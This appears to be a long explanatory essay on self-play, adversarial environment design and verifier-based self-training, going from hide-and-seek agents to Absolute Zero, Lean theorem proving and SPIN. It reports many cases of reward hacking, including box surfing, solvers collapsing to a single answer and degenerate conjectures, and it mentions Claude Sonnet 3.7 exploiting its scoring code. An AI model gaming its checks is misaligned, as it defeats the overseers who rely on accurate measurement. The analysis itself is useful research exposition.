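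At first the agents ran and chased. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build forts by pushing boxes together and locking them. About 75 million games later, the seekers learned to drag a ramp to the fort and jump in. Within another 10 million games, the hiders learned to move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there. Baker and colleagues expected no further strategies, but after 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a loose box and ride the box to the fort, and the hiders learned to lock every box before building.

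The designers had not planned these strategies, and the last two surprised them, but they had written the conditions that the strategies needed. When Baker and colleagues removed the walls and rooms, only four of the six stages appeared. When they also cut each team to one agent, only two did, and the hiders just ran away holding boxes as shields. Agents needed much more practice when each had its own locks than when teams shared them. Baker and colleagues also say that the number of possible strategies is limited, and that agents probably won't get past the six stages in this arena.

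Competition still reduced what the designers had to specify. Baker and colleagues compared it with a curiosity bonus, which rewards an agent for reaching situations it has rarely seen. Curious agents moved the boxes a lot when the bonus tracked only box positions, but far less when it tracked everything an agent could observe. Someone therefore had to choose the interesting features by hand for the curious agents, but not for the competing ones.

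The skills were also tied to the game. Baker and colleagues gave the trained agents five new tasks in the same simulated world, with some further training on each. The trained agents did slightly better than untrained agents and curious agents on three tasks. On a task that required building a shelter around a cylinder, agents that had built many forts learned slightly more slowly than agents starting from scratch.

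### Were the faults in the reward, the rules or the physics?

OpenAI's *Emergent tool use*, its announcement of the experiment, warns that building environments "is not easy" and that agents often exploit the environment or the physics engine. Box surfing worked because agents moved by applying a force to themselves, and the program allowed this whether or not they were touching the ground. A seeker that stood on a box and gripped it could therefore move both itself and the box. Packt Hub lists three more exploits that OpenAI found.

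| Behaviour | What made it possible | Where the remedy was, or would be |
|---|---|---|
| Hiders take a box and run away for ever | Nothing kept them in the arena | Reward: the 10-point penalty for leaving |
| Seekers surf on boxes | Agents could push themselves along in mid-air | The designers left it in, and the hiders learned to lock the boxes |
| Hiders force ramps out of the arena | Errors in the physics of contact | Physics, or a penalty for taking objects outside, which the designers used in a simpler arena |
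| Seekers run at a ramp against a wall and shoot upwards | Errors in the physics of contact | Physics: a more accurate model of contact |

The hide-and-seek score was exact throughout, and none of these faults was in it. The designers dealt with the endless running by adding a term to the reward, but they could have built an unbreakable wall instead. Designers can often choose whether to forbid something in the rules or punish it in the reward, so it isn't always meaningful to ask which of the two contains the specification.

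One variant of the game went wrong without any fault in the physics. Baker and colleagues scattered 50 food pellets around the arena. The seekers scored 3 points for each pellet they collected, and the hiders lost the same amount. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, during the preparation phase, the hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner and walled them in with boxes. The researchers tried different penalties for hiders that went near the walls, but the hiders still trapped the seekers. In one version, the hiders stayed away from the walls and pushed the seekers with a long box.

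The hiders protected the food very well, so they were not cheating. The designers wanted agents that could build large, complicated structures, and had hoped that guarding food would require it. As in Noam Brown's example of the 30-digit multiplications, the score was right for the contest, but the contest didn't require the skill people wanted.

### Letting an adversary build the levels

Baker and colleagues drew their arenas at random, but a program could instead choose each arena to suit what the agent needs to learn next. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) formalize this idea in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. The developer supplies an environment with free parameters θ, such as the positions of the walls in a maze, and each setting of θ gives one complete level. Environment design is the problem of finding a rule that takes the agent's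 current policy and returns a distribution over θ to train on.

The simplest rule is to draw θ at random, which is domain randomisation. It rarely produces anything as structured as a maze, and it ignores what the agent can already do. Another rule uses an adversary, a second program that learns to pick the θ on which the agent scores worst. Dennis and colleagues propose a third, which relies on a partner that plays the same level as the learner. Regret is the gap between the best achievable score on a level and the learner's score, and since nobody knows the best achievable score, the partner's score stands in for it:

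regret(θ) = partner's score on θ − learner's score on θ

Suppose the adversary can choose between three levels:

| Level | Learner | Partner | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible (walls all round the goal) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Easy (goal in plain view) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Frontier (goal behind several turns) | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

An adversary that minimises the learner's score picks the impossible level, where nobody can learn anything. One that maximises regret picks the frontier level, because the partner scores 0.9 there, which shows that the learner could do better. If the learner also reaches 0.9, the regret falls to zero and the adversary has to find a harder level.

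Dennis and colleagues call their method PAIRED. In each round, the adversary builds a level, and the learner and its partner each attempt it several times. The program estimates regret as the partner's best score minus the learner's average. Training pushes the partner and the adversary to increase this estimate and the learner to reduce it, so the three play a zero-sum game with the partner and the adversary on one team. Dennis and colleagues prove that if the game reaches an equilibrium in which that team is playing as well as it can, the learner has the smallest possible worst-case regret, but they don't prove that training will reach such an equilibrium.

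In the main experiment, the adversary places the agent, the goal and up to 50 walls on a grid, and the agent sees only a 5-by-5 patch in front of it. After training, Dennis and colleagues tested the agents on layouts designed by people. Agents trained with PAIRED reached the goal in 40% of attempts on a layout called Labyrinth and 18% on one called Maze. Agents trained against a score-minimising adversary succeeded in 10% and 0% of attempts, and agents trained on random levels failed every time. An 18% success rate is poor, but none of the agents had seen a maze in training.

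The method also replaced some hand-tuning. In a second experiment, the adversary pushed on the joints of a simulated one-legged robot, and the designers raised its strength step by step. At full strength, a score-minimising adversary made hopping impossible, and the robot's reward fell to zero. The regret-maximising adversary kept the task feasible because it gains nothing from pushes that also defeat the partner.

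### What regret leaves to the designer

Regret decides which levels to use, but somebody still has to write the set of possible levels, the goal and the test of success.

The way the designers describe the set of levels can decide whether the method works at all. Dennis and colleagues also tried an adversary that went through the grid square by square, placing a wall, the agent, the goal or nothing in each. It could build every maze that the other version could, and many more. But the longest paths that agents learned to solve averaged about 2 steps, compared with about 15 for the other version. This is probably because an untrained adversary of this kind fills the grid with walls at random, so nearly every level is impossible. Both agents then score zero, and the adversary gets no signal to improve. The other version's limit of 50 walls was knowledge about mazes that the designers put in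 by hand.

Regret is also the same for an impossible level and one that neither agent has learned to solve yet, because both agents score 0 on each.

How success is scored also matters. Dennis and colleagues prove that an agent with the smallest worst-case regret will succeed on every solvable level, provided that some policy can do so and that the scores separate success from failure clearly enough. The gap between the worst success and the best failure has to be larger than the spread of scores within either group. Suppose failures score 0 and successes score between 0.6 and 1. A policy that succeeds on every solvable level never has regret above 0.4, while a policy that fails a solvable level has regret of at least 0.6 there, so minimising the worst-case regret rules out the policy that fails.

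The reward in their own maze task doesn't meet this condition. It is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed), so successes score anywhere from 0.1 to almost 1, and a failure scores 0. If the best possible score is 0.15 on a long maze and 0.95 on a short one, giving up on the long maze gives a regret of 0.15, while taking a slow route through the short maze that scores 0.5 gives a regret of 0.45. The speed bonus weakens the guarantee because an agent that had to choose between these would have lower regret if it gave up on the long maze.

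If the score contains a loophole, regret can make matters worse. Suppose an adversary designs junctions, and the partner has already learned the Tartu cars' trick of passing red lights in the oncoming lane. On a suitable junction, the partner might score 0.9 and a law-abiding learner 0.3. The regret is 0.6, the same as on the frontier level in the maze example, so the adversary would build more such junctions and the learner would practise running red lights.

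### Varying the opponents and the tasks too

In a competitive game, how hard a level is depends on the opponent. An open field is dangerous against an attacker that charges straight ahead, while winding corridors may suit a defensive one. Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *MAESTRO*, therefore choose levels and opponents together. They illustrate the reason with the learner's regret in four environments against three opponents:

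| Opponent | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |

A program that picks the opponent and the level separately chooses those with the highest average regret, opponent C and level 3, where the regret is 0.4. A program that compares pairs finds opponent A on level 1, where the regret is 0.6. MAESTRO keeps past copies of the learner as opponents and stores the highest-regret levels found for each one.

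Samvelyan and colleagues tested MAESTRO on a laser-tag game and a two-car race. When tested on human-designed layouts and racetracks against opponents it had not met in training, the MAESTRO agent did better than agents trained by six combinations of older methods. It even beat specialists that had trained only on the layout in question. As training went on, the laser-tag levels gained more walls and then shrank, so the players met sooner. Nobody had specified this progression. The theoretical guarantee, however, covers only two-player zero-sum games.

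In all of these methods the goal stays the same while the level changes. ATLAS, the method in *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025), varies both. It gives the agent a level of rooms, doors and objects along with an instruction such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square". It represents each instruction as a reward machine, a small diagram of states in which certain events move the agent from one state to the next. Reaching the final state earns 1 point. Most random pairs of instruction and level are unsolvable, because the instruction may require a red door in a level without doors. Agents trained on random pairs solved almost nothing, while agents trained on pairs chosen by estimated regret did much better. One version of ATLAS began with a single room, one object and a one-step instruction, then repeatedly altered high-regret pairs. It did about as well as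 the versions that started from varied problems.

The program now writes tasks as well as levels, but it builds them from a vocabulary that people supplied: go to, open, pick up and put next to. People also wrote the code that decides when each event has happened, and it counts "put next to" as done when the two objects are side by side within the agent's view. If a ball already lies next to a key, the agent can complete "put the ball next to the key" by walking over and looking. Regret offers some protection, since a task that is trivial for everyone has low regret and soon drops out of training, but the definition is still wrong.

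*Asymmetric Self-Play for Automatic Goal Discovery in Robotic Manipulation* (2021) uses two agents to vary the goal for a simulated robot arm. One agent moves objects around on a table, and the other starts from the same initial arrangement and has to reproduce the result. The goal is always achievable, because the first agent has just achieved it. The second agent could push, flip, lift and stack blocks in test tasks it had not trained on, whereas an agent trained directly on a mixture of those tasks made no progress.

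A single success test covers every goal in this game by checking whether each object is close enough to its target position and angle. The designers still had to define "close enough" and rule out goals in which nothing had moved or something had fallen off the table. The goal-setter earned 5 points if the other agent failed and 1 point for a valid goal, and lost 3 points if it left an object outside a permitted area. These few rules are enough for a method that can generate an unlimited number of arrangements because each goal is an arrangement of objects, which a simulator can measure. Comparing final positions would not test a goal such as "handle the glass gently", which concerns how the robot moves.

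### Is an environment easier to specify than a reward?

Rules and environments are probably easier to specify correctly than rewards. A simulator rule usually describes one thing, such as whether an agent can push itself along in mid-air, and people can check it against the real world. They can't check the weight a car should give to a collision in the same way. Faults in an environment also tend to be visible. Anyone watching a seeker in hide-and-seek glide across the floor on a box can see that something is wrong, and Gigaflow's developers found many of their simulator's bugs by watching videos of incidents. Strong agents help find these faults because they look for weaknesses more persistently than a human tester would. One environment can also be reused for many tasks. Baker and colleagues used the same boxes, ramps and physics for hide-and-seek, the food games and the five new tasks.

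But simple rules can have surprising effects in combination. The hiders could trap the seekers only because the seekers stood still during the preparation phase, boxes were movable and pushing was allowed. Each rule is sensible, and checking them separately would not have revealed the trap.

Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024) make the sceptical case from robotics in *Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL*. They define environment shaping as everything engineers change in a simulated task to make it learnable, including the reward, the information the robot receives, the way its outputs drive the motors, the starting positions and the conditions for ending an attempt early. They see this work as the main obstacle to using reinforcement learning on many different tasks, and point out that popular benchmarks hide it because somebody has already done it.

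Park and colleagues measured the effect of engineers' choices by undoing them one at a time in standard simulated tasks. A humanoid that scored 7,554 with all the choices in place still scored 5,237 with a sparse reward instead of the shaped one. It scored 67 when the policy controlled the motors directly, and 0 when the policy received the simulator's raw data instead of selected measurements. For this robot, the reward was among the least important choices. But on a simulated hand that had to turn an object, switching to a sparse reward was enough to reduce the score from 38,777 to 0. Someone who counts only the terms in the reward can therefore badly misjudge how much people have specified.

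The choices also depend on each other. Park and colleagues tried improving one aspect at a time, keeping whatever worked best, and got stuck at combinations that they could improve only by changing at least two aspects together, and sometimes four. They then had GPT-4 write the shaping code for a four-legged robot. GPT-4 matched the human engineers when it designed only the reward, scoring 0.986 to their 0.973, and did about as well when it designed only the robot's inputs or only its motor control. When it designed the reward and the inputs together, the score fell to 0.196, and when asked to design all three, it failed to produce working code. GPT-4 is several generations old, so these results are weak evidence of what current models can automate.

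In Park and colleagues' setup, engineers may change the training environment as much as they like, but they judge the resulting robot in an unshaped test environment with the true objective. If the shaping encourages the wrong behaviour, the test score will be low, so a program can search for good shaping by trial and error, just as an adversary can search for good levels. This works only if the test is right, and Park and colleagues say they assume somebody has already defined the task.

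This suggests that programs can increasingly choose an agent's levels, opponents, starting positions and order of practice, while people remain responsible for the test. A bad choice of training conditions shows up in the agent's test results, but no amount of training will reveal that the test measures the wrong thing.

Exact rules do not supply that test. In *Carle's Game*, Davis (2021) built a simulator of grids whose cells switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. The rules are exact, and a home computer can run more than 20,000 updates per second. The simulator always returns a reward of zero, because Davis wanted agents to be creative. To get them started, Davis added rewards, including one for moving the centre of the cells that are on, meant to encourage patterns that travel across the grid. Some agents instead learned to wipe the grid clean, which made the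 centre jump to the middle and earned a large reward. In Davis's competition for the simulator, people vote on which entries are the most interesting.

A regret-maximising adversary would not have solved the Tartu researchers' problem with yielding either. It could generate thousands of junctions with correct lanes, speeds and sight lines, but without a way to compute whether a car had yielded, it could not identify the junctions where cars failed to yield.

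## Can a program that checks answers stand in for the win condition?

A computer can find out what a short program outputs by running it, which is much easier than computing whether a car has yielded. Computers can also check whether code passes a set of tests and whether every step of a formal proof is valid. Several research groups have therefore built self-play for language models in which a verifier takes the place of Go's rules. One copy of the model, the proposer, invents tasks, and another, the solver, attempts them.

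### How Absolute Zero sets and marks its own tasks

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, build every task from a program, an input, and the output the program gives for that input. The solver has to work out whichever part is missing. Suppose the program doubles a number and adds 1:

- **Deduction.** The solver sees the program and the input 3, and has to predict the output, 7.
- **Abduction.** The solver sees the program and the output 7, and has to find an input that produces it. Any input that works counts as correct.
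- **Induction.** The solver sees pairs such as 1 → 3 and 2 → 5 and a short message from the proposer, and has to write the program. The verifier also tries pairs that the solver has not seen, so a program that merely lists the visible answers will fail.

Python is the verifier. It first checks that a proposed program runs without errors, avoids software packages that could damage the system, and gives the same output when run twice. It then records that output as the right answer, so the proposer doesn't need to supply one. Finally, it marks the solver's attempts.

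The solver earns 1 for a correct answer, and loses points for a wrong or badly formatted one. The proposer's reward depends on r, the fraction of attempts in which the solver succeeds:

proposer's reward = 1 − r, or 0 if r is exactly 0 or 1

If the solver makes eight attempts, the proposer earns 0.875 when one succeeds and 0.5 when four do. Zhao and colleagues say they want moderately difficult tasks, but this formula gives the highest reward for tasks the solver can barely do. A task that is slightly too hard and one that is hopeless both earn 0, so the reward can't be used to tell them apart. The regret measure in the maze experiments has the same limitation.

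In the main experiment, Zhao and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter language model that had already learned from human text and code. The only task they supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged. After self-play, the model's average rose from 56.6 to 61.6 on three programming benchmarks and from 23.9 to 39.1 on six mathematics benchmarks, although it had practised only on code. Its overall average was 50.4, 1.8 points above the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 human-selected problems. Larger models gained more, as a 3-billion-parameter model improved by 5.7 points and a 14-billion-parameter one by 13.2.

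Most of this gain didn't depend on the proposer learning to set better tasks. In a test on a related model, full self-play raised the overall average from 39.8 to 46.8. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and gave the proposer no reward for setting tasks, the average reached 45.4.

In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) also found a limit to what the solver learns. They compared models trained with Absolute Zero to the same models before that training. The trained models did better with only a few attempts at each problem, but with many attempts the original models did as well or slightly better. This suggests that self-play mostly made the models more likely to give answers they could already find occasionally. AlphaZero, by contrast, went far beyond the random play it started from. Chae and colleagues tested only the two smaller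 sizes, so larger models may behave differently.

### Why the minimax guarantee doesn't apply

Absolute Zero's proposer and solver are not playing a zero-sum game. If the solver succeeds in two of eight attempts, the proposer earns 0.75 and the solver averages 0.25, leaving penalties aside. If the proposer sets an impossible task, both earn 0. In a zero-sum game the proposer would gain from the solver's failure, but here both earn less, so the argument that self-play leads to a strategy nobody can beat does not apply. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, the slides for a conference talk, put this under the heading "Not Real Self-Play" and compare the method to a curriculum that the model designs for itself.

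A guarantee about this game would be of little use anyway, because people want the solver to do well on their own programming and mathematics problems, and no theorem connects those to the problems the proposer tends to set.

The rewards inside the loop can therefore be misleading. The paper that accompanies the slides, *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, tracked nine rounds of Absolute Zero training with a small model. In each round, Liu and colleagues estimated, in bits, how much reusable structure a model could learn from the proposer's tasks. On abduction tasks, the solver's reward rose from 0.15 to 0.94. The estimate rose from about 49,000 bits to as high as 183,000, then fell back to 49,000, so by this measure the last tasks contained no more learnable structure than the first.

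The measure is new, and Liu and colleagues warn that few people have validated it. On induction tasks it kept jumping between roughly 76,000 and 460,000 bits, perhaps more because of the estimation method than the tasks.

### What keeps the loop from collapsing

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) studied which part of this set-up keeps training stable. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model only on deduction tasks, and varied the rewards separately from the rule that decides which tasks enter training.

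They gave the solver one of two rewards. The grounded reward compares each answer with the output that Python computed, and pays 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The self-consistency reward ignores Python's output. The solver answers each question 16 times, and each answer earns

(number of attempts that gave this answer) ÷ 16

Suppose that 12 of the 16 attempts give the same wrong answer and the other four give four different wrong answers. Each of the 12 earns 0.75 and each of the other four earns about 0.06. The average reward is about 0.58, but the solver's accuracy is 0. If one of the other four answers had been correct, it would still have earned only 0.06, and training would have made the model less likely to repeat it.

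The proposer received a higher reward when the solver failed more often. In the grounded version, Python's output determined whether the solver had failed, while the other version used the proposer's own claim about the right answer.

The data gate filters self-generated tasks before they enter training. It admitted a task only if its program ran successfully and gave the same output twice. Without the gate, any task the software could read entered training.

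Pu and colleagues ran each combination on Python and on a tiny programming language they designed, which has 15 operations, such as adding two values or taking the larger one. Programs in the tiny language always return a single whole number, so their outputs can't be ambiguous. The model could not have learned the language's syntax beforehand. The table gives the solver's accuracy after training.

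| Gate | Who supplies the answer for the proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Python | Tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | Executor | Grounded | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Executor | Self-consistency | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Proposer | Self-consistency | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Executor | Grounded | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Proposer | Grounded | 0.006 | 0.58 |
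| Off | Executor | Self-consistency | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Proposer | Self-consistency | 0.007 | 0.18 |

Every run learned with the gate on, including the one in which neither reward used Python's answer. When the gate was off, every Python run fell almost to zero, including the one in which both rewards were exact.

The runs failed in two ways. Under the self-consistency reward, the easiest way for the solver to increase its reward was to give the same answer every time, right or wrong. Within about 200 training steps, the gap between its reward and its true accuracy was close to 1, the largest possible.

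Under the grounded reward, the proposer filled the training data with programs whose output was not fixed. Some depended on Python's internal randomisation or on how it displayed decimals. Python could still compare each answer exactly with the recorded output, but the solver could not work out that output from the program.

In the tiny language, which rules out ambiguous programs by design, the grounded runs without a gate did not collapse. They didn't clearly learn anything either, since their accuracies of 0.50 and 0.58 are within the noise around the starting accuracy of 0.53. Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is enough for stability and that no reward is enough without one. The Python results support both conclusions, but in the tiny language an exact reward did prevent collapse without a gate, because the language already excluded the ambiguous programs a gate would have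 to reject.

The run where neither reward used Python's answer still had an exact check, so it doesn't show that self-play can do without one. Python ran each proposed program twice and rejected the ones that failed. The check was used to admit tasks instead of to reward answers, and it ensured that every question had exactly one answer, just as the rules of Go ensure that every finished game has exactly one result.

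This doesn't explain why agreement should lead the solver towards the truth. Pu and colleagues cite other work finding that a model can learn from its own judgement when it tends to be confident about correct answers. That condition may well hold for short, unambiguous programs, but it is less likely to hold for hard questions on which most attempts share the same mistake.

Giving the proposer better information could even do harm. With the gate off and the solver rewarded for self-consistency, training collapsed faster when the proposer's reward used Python's answers than when it used the proposer's own claims. Pu and colleagues think the better-informed proposer wrote cleaner programs, which made it easier for the solver's attempts to converge on one answer.

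### How much can the gate leak?

Pu and colleagues then changed the gate so that it still admitted every valid task but also admitted each invalid one with probability ε. They used the version in which neither reward relied on Python.

| ε | Accuracy on the trained task | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.674 | The gap between reward and true accuracy in training was 0.16 |
| 0.05 | 0.668 | The gap rose to 0.44 |
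| 0.20 | 0.651 | |
| 0.40 | 0.004 | A broader average over several kinds of task was still slightly above its starting value |
| 0.70 | | The broader average fell below its starting value |

Training can therefore go wrong well before the usual test scores show it. At a leak rate of 5%, the solver's rewards had already drifted from the truth, but its accuracy had hardly changed. At 40%, it could no longer do the task it was practising, but the broader average did not show this.

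Ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed set of tasks seems to tolerate more error. Pu and colleagues cite a finding that training with a verifier that gets up to 15% of labels wrong recovers most of the performance of training with a perfect one. They also cite a theoretical result that training makes a model worse only when the verifier accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. With a 40% leak rate, their gate was far from that point, because it accepted all valid tasks and only 40% of invalid ones. Self-play is probably more sensitive because the invalid tasks also change the proposer, which then produces more of them.

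A further run kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then let 5% of invalid tasks through. By step 500, its accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for a run that stayed strict. This is strange because the same leak rate from the start had barely reduced accuracy. It may mean that individual runs vary a lot, in which case the exact thresholds in the table are uncertain too.

Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks passed the strict filter, and the solver stopped improving once it had learned what it could from old tasks. Letting in more invalid tasks did not help. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding tasks from outside.

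### Valid tasks that teach little

A task can have exactly one answer and still be useless as practice. Zhao and colleagues tried to make Absolute Zero's tasks harder by requiring new programs to use old ones, but the model often wrote a new program that just returned the old program's result. The executor accepted these programs because they ran without errors and had definite outputs.

*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) examines a less obvious form of repetition in R-Zero, a self-play method for mathematics questions in ordinary language. R-Zero has no executor and treats the solver's most common answer as correct. It rewards the proposer most when half of the solver's attempts give that answer. To encourage variety, it penalises questions that are worded like others in the same batch.

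The questions became more alike during training, even though this penalty fell, which suggested growing variety. A puzzle about chickens and rabbits can need the same calculation as one about cars and wheels. The penalty also covered only the current batch, so the proposer returned to kinds of question it had set in earlier rounds.

Li and colleagues had a model translate each question into a short program with the names of things removed. They compared these programs with one another and with those from all earlier rounds, and penalised the proposer for similarity. On seven mathematics benchmarks, the starting model averaged 42.6. R-Zero reached 49.1 after three rounds, then fell back towards the starting level. Their method, R-Diverse, reached 52.6 after five rounds.

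R-Zero's early gains are also evidence that progress doesn't always require an exact check. Nothing in its loop has access to the right answers, yet the model improved on benchmarks that have them. Those gains didn't last, though, and five rounds is a short test of whether R-Diverse's will.

### Conjectures that nobody would want to prove

Lean is a stricter verifier than Python. It is a programming language in which people can write mathematical theorems and proofs, and a computer can check every step. A valid proof guarantees that the solver has succeeded, and without one it gets no reward.

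Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, used Lean to study long runs of self-play. They fixed a set of 3,323 mathematical statements and tried to prove as many as possible. For each statement the solver had not yet proved, a proposer called the Conjecturer wrote a simpler related one for practice. The Conjecturer received a higher reward for writing statements that the solver could prove only occasionally.

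Under this reward alone, the Conjecturer's statements got worse. By late in training, over 80% of them had conclusions of the form "this or that or the other", compared with less than 10% in the original set, and their conclusions were nearly ten times as long. The solver could prove more of these statements than it could with the remedy described below, but they helped it less with the original ones. Lean checked every proof correctly, so the problem was entirely in the choice of what to prove.

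*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) treats the same problem mathematically. It models theorems as points in a network, with related theorems connected. If the network is well connected, a proposer that moves at random from one theorem to its neighbours is enough to make the set of proved theorems grow exponentially. Real proposers tend to drift towards artificially complex theorems, so Chen and Li propose a measure of diversity and a method that increases it.

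Bailey and colleagues added a third role, the Guide, in which a frozen copy of the model scores each practice statement for clarity and for relevance to the unproved one. They multiplied the Conjecturer's reward by this score, and the statements then stayed about as short and simple as the originals.

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the original statements only | The baseline |
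| Conjecturer that ignores the unproved statements, no Guide | No better than the baseline |
| Conjecturer without training | Better than the baseline, but the solver soon mastered its statements |
| Trained Conjecturer, no Guide | Better still, with a projected long-run success rate of 65.5% |
| Trained Conjecturer with the Guide | Best, with a projected rate of 67.1% |

AlphaProof, the DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, also used a Conjecturer without further training. The Guide added a modest 1.6 points, and Bailey and colleagues advise caution about differences below 1.1. Directing the Conjecturer toward unproved statements clearly mattered more than adding the Guide.

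After 6.3 million proof attempts, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of the statements than a 671-billion-parameter version could in four attempts each. This is impressive for a small model, but it had made eight attempts at each statement in every round of training, so the comparison doesn't show that it is better at proving theorems.

The Guide judges statements rather than checking them mechanically, but its mistakes can only waste the solver's time, not make a false proof count as true. To shape its judgment, Bailey and colleagues had to read the statements from a long trial run, note the flaws and rewrite the Guide's instructions to penalize them. They expect that a frozen Guide will not be enough for the hardest problems, because the solver will need different practice as it improves.

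### Bugs that pass as bugs

Code repair has a similar weakness. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026), one model played both a generator, which inserts a bug into a working program, and a fixer, which tries to remove it. The fixer earned 1 if its program passed all the tests. The generator earned 1 if the fixer succeeded in some but not too many of its four attempts, and lost a point if its program wouldn't run or contained no bug that the tests could detect.

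The tests can show that a program is broken, but not that the bug is one a person would make. As training went on, the fixer got better at repairing the generator's bugs, but after some early progress it got worse at repairing bugs that people had made.

Choi and colleagues therefore collected 900 reference bugs, mixed them into the fixer's practice, and gave the generator a bonus for bugs that resembled them. This is similar to the penalty that Bakhtin and colleagues used in Diplomacy to keep agents' play close to human play. The table shows the share of bugs from each of four sources that each fixer repaired in 127 test programs.

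| Reference bugs used | Average | Made by people | Made by a model, edited by people | Weaker model's errors | Stronger model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain self-play) | 29.1% | 63.7% | 31.5% | 8.7% | 12.6% |
| From people only | 34.4% | 67.5% | 37.8% | 11.8% | 11.0% |
| From models only | 32.0% | 65.4% | 41.7% | 13.4% | 17.3% |
| From all four sources | 36.1% | 65.0% | 37.0% | 21.3% | 21.3% |

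The choice of reference bugs affects what the fixer learns to repair, so it is also a specification of what people want. The fixer with all four sources did much better than plain self-play on models' errors, but on people's bugs it fixed only about two more programs out of 127. The people's bugs were not quite natural, because annotators had inserted them on purpose. Even 50 reference bugs improved the results, so this specification may take little work to supply.

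### How exact are the verifiers?

In *Lean*, de Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, compares theorem proving to a game, and the comparison is a good one. Lean's rules fix which steps are legal, and the player wins when nothing remains to be proved. A small core of the software does the final checking, and other programs can check the same proof independently. This makes cheating very hard, but someone still has to write down the theorem, and Lean can't check whether the statement matches what that person meant.

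A compression program shows how far an exact statement can fall short. A general-purpose AI translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved a theorem about it, which de Moura presents in another talk. For any data smaller than one gibibyte and every compression level,

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

The theorem covers every possible input of that size, which no set of tests could do, but it doesn't establish that the compressed data is smaller. A pair of programs that copied their input unchanged would satisfy the same equation. The translated library had also passed a test suite, which was further evidence that it worked, but a solver rewarded only for proving this equation could have received the full reward without compressing anything.

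Errors can be common when a program translates the statements from ordinary language. Bailey and colleagues started with 5,000 mathematics problems that software had translated into Lean. They removed 1,677, about a third, because another language model, GPT-5 mini, classified them as impossible to prove due to a translation error. GPT-5 mini may have made mistakes, and it checked only for errors that make a statement impossible to prove. Other errors can make a statement too easy to prove. For example, if a mistranslated theorem assumes that a number is both below 0 and above 5, every conclusion follows from the contradiction, and Lean will correctly accept a short proof of the theorem.

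A solver would probably find such statements before a person did, because proving them earns a reward for little work. Skalse and colleagues would call a provable statement and the intended theorem a hackable pair whenever some proof can exploit a difference between them.

Tests for code are weaker verifiers than Lean because they cover only the cases someone wrote down. If a bug affects one input in ten, three randomly chosen tests will miss it 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Tests can also reject correct work. When Choi and colleagues prepared their benchmark, they removed 26 of its 1,140 tasks because the official solutions failed the official tests.

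A solver can also look for these gaps. Absolute Zero holds back some of the examples in its induction tasks because a solver could otherwise pass the tests with a program that stores the visible answers. Claude Sonnet 3.7 exploited a similar gap in the code that scored it when it made up a summary of a missing article.

Even the Python checks in Absolute Zero can miss flawed programs. The system runs each program twice to check that its output is fixed, but a program that picks at random between two equally likely outputs will pass half the time. Some proposed programs also contained extra variables that gave away the answer. Removing them lowered the solver's performance, so Zhao and colleagues left them in. They suspect that the solver still learns something by reasoning its way to an answer it can already see.

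Absolute Zero improved despite these gaps, but they matter more when the solver searches harder for them. A verifier that correctly judges nearly all of a weak solver's answers may misjudge many of a strong solver's, because the strong solver can find cases that the verifier's designers overlooked. KataGo's adversary found such a case in a scoring rule that had worked in tens of millions of games.

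Liu and colleagues say their proposals for keeping the proposer, solver and verifier improving together currently apply only where answers are easy to check. Bailey and colleagues are more hopeful, because people learn from problems they set themselves even though they can't always tell whether they have solved them. For mathematics in ordinary language, they suggest replacing Lean with a model trained to grade proofs, but a solver could then learn to write incorrect proofs that the model accepts.

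## What can stand in for winning in writing, advice and research?

No program can check whether an essay is well written, whether advice is wise or whether a research question is worth asking. To use self-play for such work, researchers need another way to decide which attempt was better. They have tried examples of human work, a judge's verdict, the models' own evaluations, and feedback that people design or take from real-world results.

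### Human examples as the opponent

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, train a model until nobody can tell its responses from a set of examples. Their method, SPIN, starts with a language model that has already learned from prompts paired with good responses. In each round, the current model writes its own response to every prompt. Training then makes the example response more likely and the model's own response less likely, by reducing

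loss = log(1 + e^(−λ(a − b)))

Here a is the logarithm of how many times more likely the example has become since the round began, b is the same for the model's own response, and λ is a constant. At the start of a round, a and b are both 0, so the loss is 0.69. With λ set to 1, if training doubles the probability of the example and halves that of the model's own response, the loss falls to 0.22.

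One prompt was about how most commuters in Southampton travel. The example response named buses as the usual choice in the past, with a disclaimer about lacking current data. The starting model's answer contained precise but invented figures, such as 55% by car. After one round, the model's answer included the same disclaimer and no percentages.

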